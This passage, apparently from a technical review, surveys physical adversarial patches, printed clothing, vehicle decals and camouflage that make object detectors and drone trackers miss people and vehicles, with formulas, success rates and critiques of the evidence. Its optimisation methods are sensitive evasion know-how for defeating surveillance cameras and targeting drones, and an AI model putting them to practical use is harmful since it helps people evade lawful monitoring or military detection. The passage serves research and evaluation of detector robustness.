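They took the scores before the sigmoid, the function that squeezes raw values into the range from 0 to 1. The sigmoid is almost flat near its ends, with a slope of about 0.01 at a confidence of 0.99, so little of the gradient would reach the patch if the scores were taken after it. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2026) uses the same target, restricted to scores for "person". Including both heads also makes sense for YOLO26 because users can switch between them.

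### From a cardboard square to a whole garment

Cardboard stays flat, but a shirt creases and stretches as its wearer moves. When Xu and colleagues printed the patch of Thys and colleagues on a T-shirt, it hid the wearer from YOLOv2 only 18% of the time. To model the movement of cloth, they filmed someone in a checkerboard T-shirt and tracked the corners of the squares from frame to frame. They then fitted a thin-plate spline, a smooth mapping that moves a point p = (x, y) along each axis by

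Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂y + Σ cᵢ · U(distance from p to corner i), with U(r) = r² log r

The first three terms shift, stretch and skew the whole pattern, and the sum adds local bends around the corners. When the random transformations included these deformations, the success rate on YOLOv2 was 74% in digital tests and 57% with a printed shirt.

Wu and colleagues also tried thin-plate splines, but their patches got worse, which they attribute to the harder optimisation. Xu and colleagues had fitted their splines to the recorded motion of a real shirt, whereas Wu and colleagues used random crumpling, so their patch may have been optimised for creases that seldom occur. Wu and colleagues' best sweatshirts, made without splines, hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time, counting a success only when the detector put no box on the person at all. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) added the curvature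 of the body and partial occlusion to the simulation, and reported success rates on YOLOv2 of up to 100% in static tests and 77% in dynamic ones. All these rates are for a detector from 2016, and each group chose its own test conditions.

A patch on the chest also disappears from view when the wearer turns. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested repeating the patch across the fabric. On INRIA Person, with YOLOv2's detections on the clean images treated as ground truth, the patch of Thys and colleagues lowered the detector's AP from 100 to 35.2. Random cut-outs from a tiled version lowered it only to 82.7, because most of them contained pieces of several patches but no complete one.

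Their remedy, AdvTexture, is a fabric designed so that any piece of it can fool the detector. They first train a generator built only from convolutional layers, which treat every position alike, so all parts of the fabric have the same statistical properties. Then they search for the most effective small block of input to the generator, treating the block's opposite edges as joined so that it can repeat without a seam. Cut-outs from the resulting fabric lowered AP to 36.2, almost as far as the single patch in its ideal position. AP was 47.0 without the search and 66.4 without the generator.

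Hu and colleagues had the cloth tailored and filmed people turning around in it. They averaged the success rate over nine confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9:

| Garment | Mean success on YOLOv2 |
|---|---|
| Random colours | 9% |
| Skirt | 29% |
| T-shirt | 77% |
| Dress | 89% |

The amount of visible fabric explains most of these differences, and also why the clothes worked worst from the side. In the same test, tiled patches did better than a single patch, though usually below 50%. Tiling works less well than a single patch that the camera sees whole, but it helps when the camera can't see that patch. Wu and colleagues similarly found that covering a whole shirt with copies of a patch didn't make the attack less effective.

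### Clothes and vehicles as 3D models

AdvTexture does not require simulating a body, but it produces a loud, repetitive print. In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) returned to simulation to make clothes that people might wear. Their AdvCaT patterns imitate the blotchy prints of camouflage clothing, but the colours need not match the wearer's surroundings.

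To keep the pattern in this style, the optimisation moves a set of control points, each with one of a few fixed colours, instead of setting pixels freely. A pixel usually takes the colour of the points nearest to it. Always choosing the nearest colour would give no gradient, because moving a point slightly leaves most pixels unchanged. Each colour is therefore given a probability at each pixel, proportional to the sum of exp(−d/α) over its points, where d is the distance to the pixel and α sets how soft the borders are. If one colour has a single point 10 pixels away, another has one 20 pixels away, and α is 10, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. With α at 2, the nearer colour has a probability above 0.99.

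A renderer then puts the pattern on a 3D figure in a T-shirt and trousers and places the figure in front of a photograph. The program warps the cloth, varies the light, and most often chooses viewing angles from which the detector is still confident. A sewing pattern stores the front and back of a shirt as separate flat pieces, so warping the print across the edge of one piece can bring the wrong colours onto the shirt. The researchers therefore computed the warps on a second flat map, where points that are neighbours on the body are also neighbours. They designed clothes to fool YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and a version of DETR, and people rated these clothes nearly as natural as everyday ones.

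*UV-Attack* (2025) addresses changes in the wearer's pose. It uses a neural radiance field, a network that learns from images to render a subject from new viewpoints. This version can also render people as they move. The attack averages the loss over many poses. It edits the clothing on a flat map of the body's surface, so the optimisation doesn't need gradients through the rendering network. It beat earlier methods by large margins on poses absent from its training data.

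Vehicles are easier to model than clothing because their bodywork doesn't fold. According to Hu, Chu and colleagues, designers of textures for rigid objects mostly use 3D models or a "clone network", a second network trained to imitate how the detector responds to the painted object. But a car looks quite different from the front and the side, and success can depend on the view. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) tested car-mounted patches computed for YOLOv2. They succeeded in only 10.5% to 13.8% of cases on YOLOv3, depending on the loss function. They failed almost completely from the car's side but worked very well over another range of angles. They did not work at all on Fast R-CNN or Mask R-CNN.

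### Transfer between YOLO versions and to other detectors

Thys and colleagues also found that their patch transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN. Wu and colleagues got a much better result with 10,000 training images from COCO and a loss that covers all candidates. They also tested a plain grey patch, to separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering part of the body. The table gives the AP for people on COCO:

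| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| Plain grey | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
| Computed on Faster R-CNN | 23.5 | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| Computed on YOLOv2 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 |
| Computed on YOLOv3 | 31.5 | 20.0 | 17.8 |

The YOLOv2 patch hurt Faster R-CNN slightly more than Faster R-CNN's own patch did, and hurt YOLOv3 almost as much as YOLOv3's own. These patches transferred far better than the early image-wide perturbations, which often lost nearly all their effect on a different detector. This is probably because a pattern that has to work across thousands of images and transformations can't depend on the quirks of one image and must exploit features that many detectors share. However, the sweatshirts that fooled YOLOv2 half the time did not transfer well to other detectors.

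The grey control patch accounts for 32 of the 61 points that Faster R-CNN lost to the YOLOv2 patch. Without such a control, researchers can attribute damage to the pattern that any piece of cardboard would cause. Even grey may not be neutral, since Bayer, Münch and colleagues found all their detectors unusually sensitive to medium grey. They suspect this is because training software often fills the gaps around images with that shade.

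Their study covers more recent detectors. They computed ten patches on each of 28 models from the YOLOv7, YOLOv8, YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR families, then tried every patch on every model. Patches from larger models usually transferred better than those from smaller models of the same family. The larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models produced the most damaging patches and were also the hardest to fool with patches from other families.

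Patches computed on RT-DETR and YOLO-NAS transferred worst. For RT-DETR, the optimisation probably failed to find good patches, since patches from most of the other families worked better on RT-DETR than its own did. Perhaps the optimisation target, a single highest class score, suits RT-DETR badly. The poor transfer is therefore not good evidence that transformers such as RT-DETR have weaknesses that YOLO models don't share.

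In 2026, Bayer, Becker and colleagues extended the test to YOLO11 and YOLO12. They computed patches on a medium-sized YOLOv10 and tried them on 21 standard models from YOLOv9 to YOLO12. The patches also affected these models, and those computed on versions of YOLOv10 hardened against earlier patches were often more effective than those computed on unhardened versions. Neither study includes YOLO26. An attacker could use the same target for it as for YOLOv10, but that doesn't show how well a patch from an older version would work on it.

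Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, try to improve transfer by attacking more than the confidence score. Their method, TriPatch, minimises three quantities:

- the average confidence of the boxes labelled "person";
- the overlap between these boxes and the true ones, weighted by confidence;
- the overlap among the most confident boxes, multiplied by their scores.

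A further penalty keeps the patch smooth and of medium brightness. Yan and colleagues say the third term works by making boxes delete one another during NMS. But minimising it should reduce the overlap between boxes, which lets more of them survive NMS. The term probably helps because it also lowers the scores it multiplies. In their tests on YOLOv5, removing any of the three terms weakened the attack.

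The next table shows AP for people on INRIA Person. It again counts each detector's own detections on clean images as correct, so 100 means the attack had no effect. The original table's header and the paper's text differ on which detectors were attacked. This version follows the text because the numbers make sense only that way.

| Patch computed on | YOLOv2 | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv9 | Faster R-CNN |
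|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 0.9 | 5.0 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 44.3 |
| YOLOv5 | 0.3 | 6.2 | 19.9 | 23.5 | 32.2 |
| YOLOv8 | 0.3 | 8.9 | 7.4 | 25.7 | 34.9 |
| YOLOv9 | 0.3 | 7.8 | 12.4 | 7.0 | 32.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.2 | 10.2 | 20.7 | 14.8 | 28.4 |

YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 resist patches from other detectors better than YOLOv2 does, but an AP of 12 to 26 is still a severe failure. Every YOLO patch in the table, except the one computed on YOLOv9 itself, did less damage to YOLOv9 than to YOLOv8, which agrees with the ranking by Bayer, Münch and colleagues. Faster R-CNN was the most robust, even against its own patch.

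It is less clear how much of this is due to the three-part loss. Yan and colleagues compared TriPatch with the 2019 method of Thys and colleagues only on the detector each patch was computed on. YOLOv8's AP was 16.2 with the older method and 7.4 with TriPatch, and YOLOv3's was 13.9 and 12.0. There are no transfer results for the older patches, so the good transfer may be due as much to the test images as to the new loss.

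### The price of looking natural

Most of these patches look like garish abstract art, which a guard would notice even if the camera did not. One way around this is to restrict the search to pictures that look real. According to *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), attackers have used BigGAN and StyleGAN, image generators trained on photographs, for this purpose. A generator G turns a list of numbers z into a picture, and the attacker minimises the same average score as before, but over z:

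E [score(R_θ(I, G(z)))]

A patch of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 adjustable colour values, while the generator's input vector z typically has a few hundred entries. The search can find only images that the generator can produce, and these probably don't include the most effective patterns.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, a benchmark of defences, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that two natural-looking attacks reduced detection less than AdvTexture or AdvPatch, the method of Thys and colleagues, when no defence was running. Both natural-looking attacks used pictures of dogs. GNAP searches the inputs of a GAN (a generator trained in competition with a second network, which is trained to tell its images from real ones), and DM-NAP searches those of a diffusion model, which builds a picture by gradually removing noise. The detectors' AP50 for people was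 73.5 under GNAP, 71.2 under DM-NAP, 44.4 under AdvTexture and 33.9 under AdvPatch. The paper's supplement gives an average of 92.7 over eleven detectors on clean images, so GNAP lowered AP50 by about 19 points and AdvPatch by about 59.

Even those 19 points may overstate the effect of the dog picture itself. The benchmark's thirteen attacks don't include a plain patch, and a plain grey patch in Wu and colleagues' experiment lowered detectors' scores by between 16 and 32 points. The comparison is rough because patch sizes and images differed, but a picture of a dog may hide a person little better than a blank sheet of the same size.

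Yan and colleagues found a much smaller loss of effectiveness. A GAN-based patch left YOLOv8 with an AP of 25.5, against 16.2 for AdvPatch, and Faster R-CNN with 42.5, against 39.4. The largest gap, on YOLOv3, was 21 points, about half the gap Zheng and colleagues measured. The choice of picture may explain part of the disagreement, because Zheng and colleagues kept the dog motifs of the original papers, and a different subject might have worked better. Their test images were also more varied, including scenes from COCO as well as the upright pedestrians of INRIA Person.

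An attacker may still accept a weaker patch if a defence is in place. Most of the defences that Zheng and colleagues tested recovered far less lost accuracy with the dog pictures than with AdvPatch. This was partly because the dog pictures reduced accuracy less in the first place, and partly because the defences often failed to identify them as patches.

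## What printed patterns do outside the laboratory

Researchers usually test printed patterns on detectors whose weights they have. Outside the laboratory, the detector is usually unknown, and the pattern also has to work after printing, at different distances from the camera and under different lighting.

### Colour, distance and light

Printers can't reproduce every colour that a screen can show. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and compared the scanned colours with the ones they had requested. The median difference was 14.4 on a scale where about 1 is just noticeable. Average colourfulness fell by 46%.

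They then computed two decals for the flat upper surfaces of vehicles, one limited to evenly spaced screen colours and the other to colours the printer had reproduced, with all other settings the same. They pasted the decals into rendered aerial images and tested them on four detectors and several segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The printable palette weakened the attack on two of the detectors but strengthened it on three of the six standard segmentation models. A pattern computed within a limited range of colours can therefore still work. The particular hues mattered more than their number or vividness. On one segmentation model, success rates ranged from 3.5% to 13.6% across three palettes with the same number of colours and similar lightness and colourfulness.

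Distance is a more serious limit, because each camera pixel averages the colours of the area it covers. The number of pattern pixels that fall across one camera pixel is

ρ = R · g / s

where R is the number of pattern pixels along a side, s is the length of that side in metres, and g is the width of ground that one camera pixel covers. For a 2-metre decal with 256 pixels along each side and a g of 0.056 metres, ρ is about 7. The decal is then only 36 pixels wide in the photograph, and finer detail is lost. Against the segmentation model SegFormer-B0, the printable decal succeeded 69.1% of the time from heights of 19 to 30 metres, but only 3.6% of the time from 50 to 63 metres. Success also fell from 28.9% when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. Part of this second loss comes from the design, since Shrestha and colleagues had optimised the decals only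 for nearly vertical views. Time of day mattered less, with success rates between 10.8% and 17.4%.

The detectors showed no such trend, because the decals hardly worked on them from any angle. The computed decals made the four detectors miss 2.9% to 6.8% of the vehicles, while an ordinary decal of the same size made them miss 1.1% to 4.9%. The computed pattern raised the miss rate by at most 2.6 percentage points. Testing on models the decals weren't computed for can't fully explain this weak effect, because the increase was no more than 1.9 points even on RetinaNet, one of the two models used to compute them.

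In a further test on SegFormer-B0, requiring one pattern to fit many vehicles and views reduced success more than the printing constraints did. Without those constraints, decals computed separately for each of 24 images succeeded on all of them, while a single decal for all vehicles succeeded on 58.3%. Adding the printing constraints lowered the single decal's rate to 41.7%.

Lighting is harder to simulate than geometry. In 2024, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, in *Breaking the Illusion*, filmed a printed patch in a fixed indoor scene in Graz and tried to reproduce each change of conditions digitally. The patch, computed for YOLOv3, was meant to suppress detections of objects it did not cover. Both the printed and digital versions still worked when tilted by up to about 40 degrees but failed when rotated more than about 20 degrees in their own plane.

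The printed and digital patches behaved differently when the lighting changed. With the camera's exposure fixed, strong light washed out the printed patch until it had no effect, but the digital patch still worked after digital brightening. Under a coloured lamp, YOLOv3's mAP was 40 with the printed patch and 14 with the digital one, so the printed attack was much weaker. It failed altogether under lamp colours from blue to magenta. Schack and colleagues trained a small network to match the digital colours to the photographed ones, but this did not close the gap. They describe the difference between 40 and 14 as a 64% discrepancy, but that figure comes from one lamp setting and one scene with six objects, so it doesn't show how much effectiveness a printed patch would lose elsewhere.

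### Patches on and around cars seen from above

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared a patch on a car's roof with three strips on the ground around the car. The roof patch measured about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, and each strip was 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide. They had trained the detector, a YOLOv3 model, on overhead images of cars, so they knew its weights.

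The table shows the average fall in objectness and the mAP in digital tests, where the detector's mAP was 56.2 without a patch. The last column shows how much of the original objectness remained when two parked cars were filmed in sunlight from about 40 metres up.

| Pattern | Digital fall in objectness | Digital mAP | Objectness remaining in physical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed, on the roof | 72.6% | 6.0 | 25.1% and 28.5% |
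| Computed, around the car | 85.5% | 7.5 | 42.9% and 74.8% |
| Random, on the roof | 29.1% | 20.0 | not reported |
| Random, around the car | 20.7% | 27.3 | not reported |

Woo and Lee conclude that the strips work better in digital tests and the roof patch works better in physical ones. The conclusion about physical tests is well supported for these two cars. They suggest that small placement errors and changes of viewpoint disturb the strips' position relative to the car, whereas a roof patch stays attached to it. The conclusion about digital tests depends on the measure, since the strips reduced objectness more but the roof patch reduced mAP more. Their finding that simulated weather doesn't help when computing a patch also depends on the measure. Patches computed with simulated weather usually reduced objectness less than those computed without it, but they reduced mAP more in every comparison.

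Random patterns also caused much of the drop in detection accuracy. On the roof, a random pattern lowered mAP by 36 points, compared with 50 for the computed pattern. The physical tests didn't include a random pattern for comparison, so they don't show how much of the effect came from computing the pattern.

These figures also don't show how often the detector missed a car. Driving made the roof patch slightly less effective for one of the two cars, leaving 34.3% of the car's objectness. If the original objectness was 0.9, the average left was 0.31, which could still pass a threshold of 0.25. From a drone at about 60 metres, the roof patch left 20.8% of the objectness in shade, but 50.9% and 74.6% in two tests in sunlight. The caption of the physical results cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so some of these measurements may be older than the paper.

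Shrestha and colleagues carried out a physical test on a much smaller scale. They stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each with and without its decal, at distances that imitated flight. In the 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of heights, the detector never lost a vehicle. From this they calculate, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate is at most

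1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133

This is compatible with the 12.1% that their simulation predicted, so the test can't show whether printing weakened the attack. The limit is probably too low, because the formula treats the 21 pairs as independent, although they came from only seven camera poses. With seven independent trials, the limit would be about 35%. The session's one success came from a closer photograph, outside the simulated range.

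### Drones that follow a person

The best evidence that a printed pattern can affect a commercial product comes from attacks on drones, but the systems attacked were single-object trackers. Unlike a detector, such a tracker starts with a picture of one target, such as the drone's owner, and looks for that target in later frames. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) used patterned umbrellas to make these trackers draw boxes that were too small.

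The drone then flies towards the person because of how it judges distance. An object of size s at distance d appears in the image with size

p = f · s / d

where f is the focal length in pixels. Many drones keep p constant in order to keep their distance constant. If the tracker's box shrinks to half its height while the person stands still, the drone behaves as if the person had moved away, and approaches until the box has regained its original size.

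Xie and colleagues first tested four trackers whose weights they had. The umbrellas brought the drone to within 9 metres, roughly the range of a net gun, in every trial. The starting distances ran from 6 to 12 metres, so some trials began inside that range, which weakens the result. An experimenter also carried the drone by hand instead of letting it fly.

Xie and colleagues tested three consumer drone models in ten real flights each, without knowing which trackers the drones ran. The table gives the number of flights in which the drone came within each distance.

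| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 6 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | – | – | 8 |

These failures occurred in products on sale, and Xie and colleagues reported them to the manufacturers. But six successes in only ten flights are compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%. Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. Its pattern, which Xie and colleagues had computed on MixFormer, a transformer-based tracker, looked rather like a standing person.

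That resemblance may explain much of the success. In digital tests on MixFormer itself, umbrellas printed with an ordinary photograph of the target scored 46.3% on the study's main measure, compared with 42.0% for the basic version of the computed attack. The success rates for the commercial drones cover only the computed pattern. Without flights using a photograph or a plain umbrella, it is unclear whether the drones responded to computed features or simply to a small human figure. The result is also weak evidence about hiding people from a detector, because the attack works only if the tracker continues to report a target.

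### Traffic signs and commercial cars

Cars that read traffic signs provide a more direct test of detectors in products. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against a commercial car's sign recognition and claimed to be the first such demonstration. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether such attacks work on commercial cars in general. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024 and tried to keep the cars from detecting stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs.

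Wang and colleagues recreated three published attacks and computed each on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which made 30 combinations of attack, surrogate model, car and sign. They drove past each sign three times. The car recognised the sign every time in 28 combinations and missed it every time in the other two, which both involved the same car and the stop sign.

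The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of transfer between academic models. The published rates also didn't predict which attack would do best on the cars. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, while the attack with the lowest, 18.9%, produced one of the two successes.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars remember signs. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. Inventing a sign requires only one success. If an attack works with probability p at each of n independent moments, the chances are

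hiding: pⁿ

inventing: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over ten moments, an attack with a 90% chance of hiding a sign at each one keeps it hidden throughout only 35% of the time. An attack with a 10% chance of causing a false sign detection at each moment succeeds at least once 65% of the time. When Wang and colleagues accounted for the system's memory of earlier detections, some hiding attacks with published success rates of about 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had the model's weights.

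Memory doesn't explain the results on the four cars, though. The car that missed the stop signs had memory, and the only car without memory resisted every attack. Differences between the unknown commercial detectors and the two surrogates are probably at least as important. The tests also took place at 5 mph, so each car had more time to detect the sign than it would in normal traffic.

### Shirts, roadside cameras and striped trucks

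Several patterns attracted public attention in 2026, but the evidence for them is much weaker than the evidence in these studies. The artist Simon Weckert designed a pink and green shirt in response to new police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a Berlin underground station. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes holding the shirt up to a camera on which Weckert had installed YOLO. The "person" box disappeared, then returned when Koebler took the shirt away.

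This is a first-hand observation of a pattern working against a model that its designer had used to develop it. Koebler doesn't describe a comparison with an ordinary shirt. Weckert doesn't know what software the police use and says he can't be certain the shirt works on their cameras. He plans a new pattern for each new YOLO version, so he evidently doesn't expect one design to keep working.

A similar project, noRecognition, targets roadside cameras. Its founder, the security researcher Bill Swearingen, spent a year developing the patterns with a system that learned from 31 million tests, according to Bitdefender. The patterns are meant for clothing as well as cars (Tsui, 2026, *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*). In August, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, Swearingen and the video channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one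 of the patterns and drove it past a camera made by Flock, which makes licence plate readers. Swearingen said afterwards that they had proved the pattern effective, TechSpot reported, and Donut Media planned to release a video.

The claim therefore rested on the designer's own account of a single demonstration. Repeated passes by the same car with and without the pattern, checked against the camera's records, would be much stronger evidence. Even if the pattern worked, it would defeat only the software, because the camera would still record the car and a person watching the footage could see it.

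Weckert and Swearingen developed their patterns by testing them against detection software. There is no evidence that anyone did this for the black-and-white stripes that appeared on Russian military trucks in occupied parts of Ukraine. RFE/RL asked two experts whether the stripes might confuse drones that use AI to find targets. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy said they would affect a detector if its training images contained no such patterns. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin likewise said the paint makes a truck unlike the images the model has learned from, and may be more effective than many people realise.

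Both describe a plausible mechanism, but neither reported a measurement, and the effect depends on training data that outsiders haven't seen. Two of the aerial studies suggest how widely it might vary. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a random pattern on the roof cut mAP from 56.2 to 20.0, whereas the ordinary decal in Shrestha and colleagues' simulation made detectors miss at most 4.9% of vehicles. Neither study tested a truck with stripes over its whole body.

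A truck could still be hit even if its paint confuses the detector. The Hornet drones used in these attacks reportedly let an operator select a target, which AI may have flagged, before the drone flies at it. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology organisation, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike, and Humphreys pointed out that people can easily recognise a painted truck. He also expects any paint scheme to work only briefly, until developers retrain the model on thousands of images of it, and the painters can then change the design. Pictures of a truck with swirls instead of stripes have already appeared, but they don't show whether the stripes had worked or stopped working.

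## How box detectors respond to objects that match their background

The stripes on those trucks are easy for people to see, but most camouflage hides an object from both people and detectors, because detectors rely on many of the same visual differences that people do.

### What camouflage removes from an image

Background matching gives a surface the colours and texture of its surroundings. A simple edge filter subtracts the brightness on one side of a border from the brightness on the other. For a grey hare of brightness 120, the filter gives 110 against snow of brightness 230, but only 5 against rock of brightness 125. If neighbouring pixels of the rock differ by 20, the filter responds more strongly to the rock's texture than to the hare's outline.

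Disruptive colouring breaks up an object's outline with light and dark patches that run to the edge of the body, where some of them merge with the background. The borders between patches are then stronger than the border of the body, so the visible edges don't form the shape of an animal or a person. Military prints often combine disruptive colouring with background matching, while branches and nets also cover part of the outline.

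Light from above normally makes an animal's back brighter than its belly, and this shading makes the body look round. Many animals have dark backs and pale bellies, a pattern called countershading, which cancels the effect. If the back receives 1.5 times as much light as the belly but reflects 40% of it, while the belly reflects 60%, both look equally bright (1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6) and the body looks flat.

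In *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*, Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2024) tested a small detector, YOLOv4-tiny, on two photographs, one of a dune landscape and one of an Amsterdam street. They pasted a figure in various suits at many positions in each photograph and averaged the detector's confidence score for a person. The average was 0.63 for suits in the colours of the scene and 0.77 for suits in the colours of the other scene. It was 0.85 for plain suits and 0.55 for suits with a blotchy pattern that imitates natural textures. Adding shading that was roughly the reverse of countershading raised the score at close range.

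Six people, including two co-authors of the study, then searched for the figure in 64 of the images. They generally took longer when the detector's confidence was lower (a rank correlation of −0.65). One suit, with blotches in dune colours, was an exception. In the street scene, people found suits in street colours harder to spot, but YOLO had great difficulty detecting the dune-coloured blotches, especially close up. Van der Burg and colleagues think the strong contrasts broke up the human form. The detector's confidence rose at greater distances, where the blotches blur.

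### Outlines, boxes and classes

Most research on camouflaged objects uses segmentation, in which a model marks every pixel as object or background without naming the object. This suits the problem because the remaining evidence often consists of slight differences along the object's boundary, and the outlines used in training mark exactly where those differences are. Four datasets dominate this work. The table combines descriptions from *CPD-UAV* (2026) with image counts from *Laplace-guided fusion network for camouflage object detection*.

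| Dataset | Images | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| CHAMELEON | 76 | Animals |
| CAMO | 1,250 camouflaged, 1,250 ordinary | Animals, artificial patterns and body art |
| COD10K | 10,000, of which 5,066 camouflaged | 78 classes, mainly animals |
| NC4K | 4,121 | Mostly natural camouflage, some artificial |

Researchers usually train on 3,040 images from COD10K and 1,000 from CAMO and test on the rest, as Niu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do in *Modality-Specific Hierarchical Enhancement for RGB-D Camouflaged Object Detection*. If every test image contains a camouflaged object, a model never has to decide whether there is one. *Is There Really a Camouflaged Object?* (2026) therefore introduced OPC16K, in which 7,245 of the 16,245 images show either empty scenes or objects that are easy to see, with no camouflaged object.

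Datasets of camouflaged people are smaller. ACD1K has 1,078 images of people in ghillie suits and tactical clothing. *CPD-UAV* has 1,061 drone images of people crouching or hiding in clothes that blend in with forest and mountain terrain. All but 132 of these must have come from 15 videos, so it has far fewer independent scenes than images. *Camo-M3FD* (2026) has both visible and thermal images of pedestrians. Liu and Di assembled 3,000 annotated images of military targets for *Extraordinary MHNet*.

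In *Toward Realistic Camouflaged Object Detection*, Xin, Wu and colleagues (2025) turned three of the segmentation datasets into tests for box detectors. They drew each box through the outermost pixels of an object's outline and corrected it by hand where necessary, such as where a branch had split an animal in two. They also gave every object a class.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Test images |
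|---|---|---|---|
| COD10K-D | 68 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| NC4K-D | 37 | 2,863 | 1,227 |
| CAMO-D | 43 | 744 | 497 |

Xin and colleagues argue that a rescue team, or a program that counts animals, needs to know where an object is but not its exact outline. Outlines also take longer to draw and compute. With the same backbone, Mask R-CNN, which predicts outlines, needs about 290 billion operations per image, while Faster R-CNN, which predicts only boxes, needs 177 billion. *CPD-UAV* argues that boxes are often too coarse for wilderness searches. Rescuers can act on a box, however, so the stronger argument for outlines is that they help a model learn. The new benchmark also requires detectors to name the object, which may be a bigger change than the switch to boxes, because a detector that finds an insect still fails if it picks the wrong one of 68 classes.

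### Scores after training on camouflaged images

Xin and colleagues trained each detector on the benchmark's training images and averaged the results over ten runs. The table gives the strict mAP. GLIP and Grounding DINO are vision-language detectors, which match image regions with class names given as text and have learned from very large collections of images and descriptions.

| Detector | Backbone | COD10K-D | NC4K-D | CAMO-D |
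|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv7-L | CSPDarknet | 3.8 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 4.7 |
| YOLOv8-L | CSPVOVNet | 9.7 | 23.5 | 25.4 |
| Deformable DETR | ResNet-50 | 12.2 | 27.4 | 13.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | Swin-L | 32.1 | 49.1 | 34.2 |
| GLIP | Swin-L | 40.2 | 76.9 | 63.0 |
| Grounding DINO | Swin-B | 58.7 | 79.9 | 68.6 |

YOLO26, by comparison, scores between 40.9 and 57.5 on COCO's ordinary photographs, depending on its size. Camouflage is only one reason for the gap. COD10K has 3,040 camouflaged training images, or about 45 for each of its 68 classes, which is very few for learning to tell species apart. COD10K-D also contains many images without any object, where every detection is an error. Every detector in the table scores higher on NC4K-D, which has about 77 training images per class and no images without objects.

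Newer YOLO versions do no better. In *YCDa*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the small versions of three YOLO models on the same datasets, starting from Ultralytics' pre-trained weights. On COD10K-D, YOLOv8 scored 11.2, YOLO11 10.4 and YOLO12 8.5, while the transformer RT-DETR-L reached 18.4. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the more capable models rely too much on colour, which camouflage makes misleading.

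There is little evidence for this. The three YOLO scores on CAMO-D were 20.5, 21.4 and 20.4, so they did not decline. On COD10K-D, a module that reweights the network's features improved YOLO12 as much as separating colour from brightness did. Differences of two or three points may come from the training settings, since the small YOLOv8 in this study scored higher on COD10K-D than the large one in the study by Xin and colleagues.

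Detectors with broader pre-training do much better. In *SDDF*, Liang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) combined the three box datasets, removed images without camouflage and added pictures of fire ant nests. YOLOv8 models trained from scratch on this collection scored between 18.6 and 23.7. YOLO-World, a vision-language detector built on YOLOv8, scored between 39.3 and 46.9 after fine-tuning. It had both pre-training and written descriptions of each class, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

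Vision-language detectors do not always rank in the same order. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 40 classes and tested them on these and 47 others, the medium-sized YOLO-World scored 43.3 and the small Grounding DINO 34.8. They suspect that Grounding DINO performs poorly with the long descriptions they used.

### The same vehicles with and without camouflage

Liang and colleagues tested YOLO-World, without fine-tuning, on classes that appear in both their collection of camouflaged objects and LVIS, a dataset of ordinary images. The detector performed substantially worse on the camouflaged objects. Using shared classes helps isolate the effect of camouflage, which a comparison between camouflaged animals and everyday objects can't do because the classes differ.

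*MCOD* (2025) extends such testing to multispectral images, but the clearest figures come from ordinary photographs of military vehicles. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues fine-tuned a Grounding DINO model on 360 photographs of 15 types of vehicle without camouflage. When they tested it on seven of these types, the strict mAP fell from 86.6 on 190 images without camouflage to 56.8 on 303 images with it.

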